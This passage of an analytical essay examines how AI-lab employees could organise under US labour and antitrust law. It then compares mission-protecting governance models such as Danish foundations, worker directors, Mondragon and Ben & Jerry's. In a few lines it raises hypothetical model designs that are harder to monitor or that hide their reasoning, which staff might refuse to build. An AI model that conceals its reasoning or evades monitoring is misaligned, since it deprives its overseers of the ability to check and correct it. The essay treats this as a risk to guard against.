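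American employees are at an earlier stage. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. It aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". She asked those staying in their jobs to think about how to use their leverage.

In November Astral Codex Ten went further and proposed an employee organisation at each developer. These groups would not need to win an election or call themselves unions. They could press the companies to admit evaluators by a fixed date, publish how much computing power goes to safety, and treat staff fairly in leak inquiries. They could also make a company's promises more credible, because employees would protest if it broke them.

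That last idea would help with the problem at Marram and Tolven. Employees can often see whether a large training run is going on, so an organised staff makes secret cheating more likely to be discovered. A credible strike threat also changes the payoffs. If Marram's researchers would strike whenever it raced against a paused Tolven, and the strike lowered Marram's payoff by 2, racing alone would be worth 2 instead of 4, and Marram would do better to pause.

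Several of Astral Codex Ten's claims about the law need qualifying. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees' "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", which usually requires only two people acting together, with or without a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court protected seven non-union machinists who walked out because their workshop was freezing. But the activity must relate to their interests as employees. The table estimates how likely various safety demands are to be protected.

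| Demand | Likely protection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fair rules on discipline and talking to evaluators | Strong | Staff can lose their jobs over them |
| Limits on automating researchers' jobs | Strong | Directly about employment |
| More staff for safety teams | Moderate | Workload counts, the company's safety budget may not |
| Outside audits of models | Weak | Mostly about the product |
| No models that hide their reasoning | Weak | A design decision |
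| A pause in training to protect the public | Weak | A benefit to everyone, not to staff in particular |

Astral Codex Ten counts outside audits among the workplace issues, which seems optimistic unless the demand is about how the audits affect staff. Its recommendation of automation as a first cause to organise around is better supported. Bansal (2026) reports in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley’s AI Push* that more than 1,600 Meta workers signed a petition against the company's collection of their computer activity to train AI. Only 62 people from Meta were on the first-day list of "Pacing the Frontier". The two campaigns may have reached different groups of staff, but the gap is large enough to suggest that people organise more readily over their own jobs.

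The company does not have to agree to even a strong demand, and it does not have to bargain with a group that has not shown majority support. If it did recognise a union, it would have to bargain over matters such as pay and discipline, but probably not over which model to build.

The Act excludes supervisors, meaning anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or responsibly direct other employees. It also excludes managers who help make company policy. A researcher who runs her own experiments is protected, but the head of her team may well not be, and a chief scientist certainly isn't. This is a problem for organisers because the people a developer would find hardest to replace are often team leaders, whom it could legally dismiss for joining.

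*Company support.* Astral Codex Ten suggests that staff who dislike the word "union" could call theirs a "research council", and that even employees who trust their executives should organise. They would have to keep those executives out of it, because the Act bars an employer from dominating or financing a body that represents staff over working conditions. If OpenAI set up the research council and paid for its meetings, it could be breaking the law even if staff and executives were on good terms.

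An employer may not dismiss people for a lawful strike over working conditions. It can hire permanent replacements, but the strikers keep a right to be recalled when there is a vacancy, so Astral Codex Ten is not quite right to describe this as a way for a company to fire them afterwards. If the employer provoked the strike by breaking labour law, it has to give the strikers their jobs back.

Refusing one task is legally riskier than walking out, although employees who walk out lose their pay. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI's staff jointly refuse to work on a design that makes models harder to monitor. If they kept doing their other work and drawing their salaries, the labour board would probably treat this as a partial strike, which the National Labor Relations Act does not protect even when the dispute is about working conditions. Employees on employer-sponsored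 visas have more to lose, because after a dismissal they generally have at most 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave the country.

A special rule applies to employees who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" where they work. It would cover a laboratory full of toxic gas, but probably not a model that might someday kill people everywhere, since that danger is no greater in the office than outside it.

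Astral Codex Ten argues that legal protection for joint action hardly matters, because no developer would dare dismiss dozens of its best researchers. That is plausible for a large group of senior researchers, but it offers little reassurance to the first two people who join. None of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed is publicly known to have got their job back.

### Can staff at rival companies make a pact?

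The companies themselves risk violating antitrust law if they agree to slow down. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good motive is not a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding was justified because bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. A court might treat a joint pause in AI training more leniently than a ban on bidding, but lawyers could not promise that in advance.

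However, the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961) that antitrust law does not stop competitors from jointly asking the government for legislation. This is probably one reason so many executives could sign "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to act and contained no agreement between the companies.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that employees could go further than their bosses in coordinating across companies. In its hypothetical example, OpenAI's executives insist on building a design that is harder to monitor because Anthropic will build it otherwise. OpenAI's staff then call their counterparts at Anthropic, who promise to strike if Anthropic builds it, so neither company gains by building it first.

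American antitrust law gives workers more room to coordinate than it gives companies. Congress exempted ordinary union activity in 1914, and the Supreme Court strengthened the exemption in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941). But the exemption applies only when a union pursues its own members' interests and does not combine with "non-labor groups", such as employers. Staff at two developers could fairly safely coordinate a campaign for better whistleblower protection. It is much more doubtful that the exemption would cover a pact about model design, because the pact's purpose would be to restrict what the companies build.

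The legal risk would be greater if management were involved. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), an electricians' union in New York had joined with local manufacturers and contractors to keep out competitors' equipment, and the Court found that the union had lost its antitrust exemption. If Altman and Amodei quietly encouraged their employees to demand the same restriction, a court could see this as an agreement between the two companies, with the employees as go-betweens. Astral Codex Ten concedes that its example may "straddle the border of legality", but expects any penalties to be weak and to come too late to matter. Prosecutors would be unlikely to bring criminal charges against researchers over a safety pact. But a customer or competitor who could prove losses could sue for three times the amount, a serious risk for an organisation with a few hundred members and no money.

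A safer course is for each company's staff to make a demand of their own employer publicly. Marram's employees could ask Marram to pause, under an evaluator's supervision, if Tolven does, and Tolven's employees could ask Tolven to pause on the same terms if Marram does. The two groups would have to decide separately and make no promises to each other. If both companies accepted, their lawyers would still want a government agency to approve or supervise the arrangement, which would require some of the tools that "Pacing the Frontier" asked Washington to develop.

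## What other mission-driven companies show

OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements are too new to have faced a takeover or a long slump. Companies in other industries have had similar ones for much longer. Danish foundations control some of Europe's largest businesses, German employees elect company directors, Basque workers own their factories, and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's kept an independent board after Unilever bought it in 2000.

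For each arrangement, it helps to ask who could enforce the mission, who paid when it cost money, and whether the protection lasted after the company changed owners. These questions can be only partly answered from existing research, because most studies measure profits, wages or company survival, and a company can do well on all three while abandoning its purpose.

### Danish industrial foundations

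An industrial foundation is an independent nonprofit body that owns a business. According to *What Do We Know about Industrial Foundations* (2023), it has no owners or members, and it may earn profits but can distribute them only to charity. The founder cannot take the company back. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts more than 1,300 foundations in Denmark, about 400 of which are economically significant. The best known keep control through supervoting shares. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 77% of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk but only about 28% of the shares, and the Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg in a similar way.

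The main study of how such companies behave is *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018). It compared 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 other Danish companies between 2003 and 2012.

| | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Share of assets financed by equity, not debt | 52% | 42% |
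| Score for long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

These raw figures exaggerate the effect of foundation ownership. Founders typically set up a foundation about 30 years after starting the business, so companies that failed early never became foundation-owned. But the survival gap is also large among companies that had already reached age 30. About 70% of the foundation-owned ones survived to 60, compared with 20% of the others. The gap in equity is smaller when compared with family-owned companies, at about six percentage points after adjusting for size and profitability.

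The evidence that foundation-owned companies invest for the longer term is weak. They scored slightly higher than Danish companies in general on an index of long-term investment, but lower than other large companies and about the same as family-owned ones. The data on research spending were poor. Earlier studies suggested that foundation-owned companies are about as profitable as others, but Thomsen and colleagues did not test whether longer horizons improved their returns. They also acknowledge that patient founders may be more likely to choose foundation ownership in the first place. Nine industrial foundations, including Novo Nordisk's and Carlsberg's, helped pay for the research. The foundations guaranteed the researchers' freedom, but an independently funded replication would still be useful.

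Foundations intervene in the companies they own. Executives at foundation-owned companies left less often overall, but a loss-making year raised departures more than it did at other companies. In a recent example, Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors announced in October 2025 that they would step down because they disagreed with the foundation about how quickly to renew the board. The company had lost ground to Eli Lilly in weight-loss drugs. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company's board. The foundation had real control, but used it to make the company more competitive, much as an impatient investor would have done.

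Sørensen's double role may have a drawback. A 2013 study of 113 foundation-owned Danish companies, by the law professor Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, found that those with more distance between the foundation's board and the company's managers performed better. OpenAI's two boards overlap heavily. The Danish result is about profit, but a foundation board too close to its company to judge its finances well would probably struggle to judge its safety record too.

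Evidence that foundations protect a *mission* is much thinner. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study of companies in 28 countries, where foundation-owned companies scored 7.7–8.3 percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance ratings. Companies earn these ratings partly by having policies and publishing reports, so a high score does not prove that a company gave up any profit.

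Individual cases show more about enforcement. In Denmark, a state regulator supervises the foundations and must approve changes to their charters. In the United States, state attorneys general do that job. The charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey funds a school for poor children, and in 2002 it tried to sell the company to diversify its wealth. Employees and local residents protested, and Pennsylvania's attorney general persuaded a court to halt the sale. The trustees then turned down a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley.

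The trust's beneficiaries might well have been better off with the money, so it is debatable whether the attorney general defended the trust's mission or only the town's interests. But he showed that a public official can stop a charity from giving up control, at least when many voters want him to. Delaware's and California's attorneys general have similar powers over OpenAI, though they would notice a planned sale much sooner than a risky training run.

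### Directors elected by workers

Worker directors are the best-studied arrangement because a change in German law created something close to an experiment. Until 1994, nearly all German stock corporations had to let workers elect a third of the supervisory board, which appoints and can dismiss the executives. Parliament then dropped this rule for companies with 500 or fewer employees that incorporated on or after 10 August 1994, but kept it for older companies.

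In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020) compared companies incorporated in the two years before that date with those incorporated in the two years after. The cut-off was a last-minute political compromise, so founders had little chance to plan around it.

Worker directors made hardly any difference to pay. After adjusting for the mix of staff, the estimated effect on wages was between 0.4% and 2.3%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the study ruled out an effect above about 4%. Workers' share of the companies' income did not rise either. The companies with worker directors had, if anything, more machinery and buildings, although critics had long predicted that worker directors would deter investment by demanding higher wages. An NBER summary put the difference at 40–50%, but Jäger and colleagues later narrowed the study to wages, so the exact figure is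 less certain than the finding that investment was not harmed. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* also reports no apparent loss of profits or access to outside finance.

Finland introduced a weaker form of worker representation in 1991. Workers at companies with at least 150 employees gained a right to representation, but each company could negotiate the form. Most representatives sat on management teams, where they could speak but almost never vote. *Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) compared companies on either side of the threshold before and after the law. Output per worker rose by about 7% at the larger companies relative to the smaller ones. Departures that left people without a job fell by about two percentage points, or 14%.

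The law had no clear effect on how many employees left for other jobs. This is evidence against Hirschman's idea that employees with a voice are less likely to leave, though Finland was in a deep recession and few other jobs were available.

Both studies are strong evidence that a company can give staff a formal role without damaging itself. In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) report similar findings from France, where labour relations are more hostile. They think the effects are small partly because the rights are weak, as shareholders can nearly always outvote worker directors. German supervisory boards usually decide unanimously, so a minority may have some real authority without winning votes. In Finland, however, fewer than 5% of 111 representatives surveyed in 2020 felt able to influence strategic decisions.

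None of this research tests whether worker directors keep a company to its stated purpose. The Finnish representatives' main goals were good working conditions and avoiding layoffs. At Volkswagen, workers' representatives held half the seats on the supervisory board while the company fitted diesel cars with software to cheat emissions tests, and they did not stop it. They may not have known, which would mean that holding half the seats did not ensure they learned of serious misconduct.

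### Mondragon

Mondragon, a group of about 80 cooperatives that began in Spain's Basque Country in 1956, goes much further. It employs roughly 70,000 people. In each cooperative, every member has one vote regardless of how much money they have invested, so outsiders cannot buy control. The members elect a council that appoints the chief executive.

Giving each worker one vote makes it harder to raise money, since investors get no say. Mondragon's members each pay in roughly €15,000 when they join, often in instalments. The cooperatives keep most of their profits, partly in reserves that no member can withdraw and partly in personal accounts that members receive when they retire or leave. The group also set up its own bank in 1959 and moves money from profitable cooperatives to struggling ones. When Eroski, its supermarket chain, needed more money than these sources could provide, it sold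 savers a kind of permanent debt that carried no votes. This debt lost much of its value after the 2008 financial crisis.

This system has supported a large industrial group, but members and other workers do not share the risks equally. Mondragon's foreign factories are mostly ordinary subsidiaries, whose employees cannot vote in the cooperatives that own them. Many temporary workers in Spain are not members either. The appliance maker Fagor collapsed in 2013 after the other cooperatives refused to put in more money. The group found jobs or early retirement for most of Fagor's Basque members, but employees of Fagor's subsidiaries in France and Poland had no claim to the same help.

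Cooperatives still seem to be durable. The economist Gabriel Burdín compared worker-managed and conventional companies in Uruguay between 1997 and 2009 and found that the worker-managed ones were 29% less likely to close in a given period. But as with Danish foundations, the kinds of company that become cooperatives may be sturdier to begin with. Members can also decide to leave a wider group of cooperatives. In December 2022, the members of Orona and Ulma, two of Mondragon's largest cooperatives, voted to leave the group, though both companies remained cooperatives.

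Mondragon's members have enforced its purpose fairly well because that purpose is largely to give them good jobs. An AI developer's purpose is to benefit people who do not work there. Employees who controlled the developer might care a great deal about those people, but their votes would protect outsiders no more than Mondragon members' votes protected Fagor's workers in Poland.

### Ben & Jerry's after the sale to Unilever

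Ben & Jerry's is the closest precedent for a mission board inside a larger company. Unilever paid $326 million for it in 2000, and the merger agreement divided control of the business:

- An independent board at Ben & Jerry's had primary responsibility for its social mission and for protecting the integrity of the brand.
- Most of its members were "Class I" directors, who chose their own successors.
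- Unilever had responsibility for finance and operations, and appointed the chief executive after consulting the board.
- Unilever had to keep funding the charitable Ben & Jerry's Foundation.

The two sides stayed out of court for two decades. The trouble began when a decision fell under both halves of the agreement. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank because sales there conflicted with its values. Pension funds in several American states then dropped or restricted their investments in Unilever. In 2022 Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to a local businessman, Avi Zinger, who would keep selling in the West Bank.

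Ben & Jerry's independent board considered the sale a matter of mission rather than operations, and sued. It argued that the founders had insisted on explicit language to protect the brand's integrity (Fortune, 2022). In August 2022, a judge refused to block the sale because Ben & Jerry's had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. The two sides settled that December, and Zinger kept the business.

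Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again in November 2024, accusing it of silencing the company on Gaza. By May 2026 the board was on its fourth amended complaint, which alleged a "coordinated effort" to strip the board of its powers and accused Unilever of forcing out Ben & Jerry's chief executive and chair, according to BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry’s and Unilever’s court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026). Unilever maintained that the contract allowed its actions.

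By then Ben & Jerry's belonged to the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which Unilever had spun off in December 2025 while keeping a 19.9% stake. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight Ben & Jerry's directors had gone within two months of the spin-off. New nine-year term limits, which counted years already served, had removed three of them, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. The two remaining directors had links to Magnum and Unilever. Magnum says that directors had become ineligible and that it acted within its contractual rights, according to ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry’s legal battle* (2026).

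The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's parent also withheld funding that it had approved under the original agreement, and the Foundation then asked to join the lawsuit (McQuiston, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*). Magnum said that an audit had found weaknesses in the Foundation's controls. A court let the Foundation join in March 2026, but this success did not last long.

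On 21 August, Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth, and made Magnum the main defendant in place of Unilever (Insurance Journal, *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Suit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism*, 2026). He ruled that neither the Class I directors nor the Foundation had the right to sue on the company's behalf (DairyReporter, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever*, 2026). Part of the dispute over the board continues. The two claims that survived in full are about unpaid money (RetailDetail, *Rechter verwerpt meeste klachten Ben & Jerry’s tegen Unilever*).

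The ruling shows that the agreement is weakest on enforcement. The agreement's promises may still bind Magnum, but the people with the strongest reason to enforce them cannot do so in the company's name, and Magnum has no reason to make its own subsidiary sue it. Founders who copy this model would need to give the independent directors a right to sue in their own names, pay for their lawyers in advance, and stop the parent from changing the rules on who can be a director.

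Magnum's best argument is that a board that picks its own members needs someone to hold it to account. In September it accused Mittal of having been "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", as Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reported. She had sued Unilever for defamation in March, alleging a campaign to "vilify, denigrate and intimidate" her into leaving, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Ben & Jerry's Chair Sues Unilever for Defamation* (2026). The courts have not settled who is right. Even if Magnum's complaints about her are fair, they would justify replacing her, but hardly the loss of nearly every independent director.

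Fortune (2026) reported that Ben & Jerry's co-founder Ben Cohen now runs a campaign called "Free Ben & Jerry's". He wants to buy the brand back, but Magnum has repeatedly refused to sell.

### How far this applies to AI developers

| | Who could enforce the purpose | Who paid when it cost money | After a change of owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish foundations | The foundation's board and a state regulator | The foundation, through smaller grants, and outside investors | A sale is rare, because the foundation's charter usually commits it to keeping the company |
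| German worker directors | Nobody, if shareholders outvoted them | No study measured this | The legal right to seats continues |
| Mondragon | Members, by voting | Members, and often non-members | Members decide whether to sell or leave |
| Ben & Jerry's | The independent board, until it lost its members | Unilever, until it sold the Israeli business | Nearly all the independent directors were gone within two months |

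The best-designed studies, the German and Finnish ones, cover wages, jobs and productivity. The evidence on missions comes mostly from single cases and sustainability ratings. Even the strongest Danish result, on company survival, should be applied cautiously to a safety mission, because an industrial foundation usually exists to preserve its company, while OpenAI's mission might one day require the company to close.

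*Capital.* Thomsen and colleagues think foundation ownership suits companies that can fund much of their expansion from their own cash flow. OpenAI raised $122 billion from investors in March 2026 alone. Supervoting shares reduce this obstacle by letting a company raise outside capital while its foundation keeps most of the votes. If a foundation owned all of Marram, worth $10 billion, through shares with ten votes each, Marram could sell almost $100 billion of new one-vote shares at an unchanged price before the foundation lost its majority. The foundation would then own about 9% of Marram, and investors would bear most of the cost of any delay. They could not outvote the foundation, but they could refuse to invest again if Marram needed another $100 billion the following year.

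A cooperative cannot avoid this problem in the same way. Investors expected Anthropic to be worth about $1.5 trillion when it listed, and it had roughly 5,500 staff in July. For the staff to own the company outright, each would have to hold about $270 million in shares on average, whereas a new member at Mondragon pays about €15,000.

Patience is valuable to a drug maker whose products take ten years to develop, but AI developers compete over months. No study of foundations measures whether they hold a company back while its rivals move ahead. Novo Nordisk's foundation pushed the company to move faster when a competitor overtook it.

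Worker directors in Germany mostly represent people who live on their wages, but AI employees may also be paid in shares. A researcher with $5 million of stock in her employer loses $500,000 if a delayed release lowers the share price by 10%. Directors elected by staff like her might vote much as investors would. They also might not, because many AI employees have given up equity or pledged it to charity. The European studies can't show which is more likely because the workers they covered had so little of their wealth in the company.

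The Finnish model looks the easiest to copy. A developer could let its safety researchers elect a representative who attends board meetings and can speak but not vote. This would not stop a determined chief executive, but test results could reach the directors without first passing through several managers. Nothing in the Finnish data suggests that it would make the company less productive. The representative would need access to unreleased models and the freedom to report back to colleagues. After the leak inquiry at OpenAI, executives might find the reporting harder to accept than the access.
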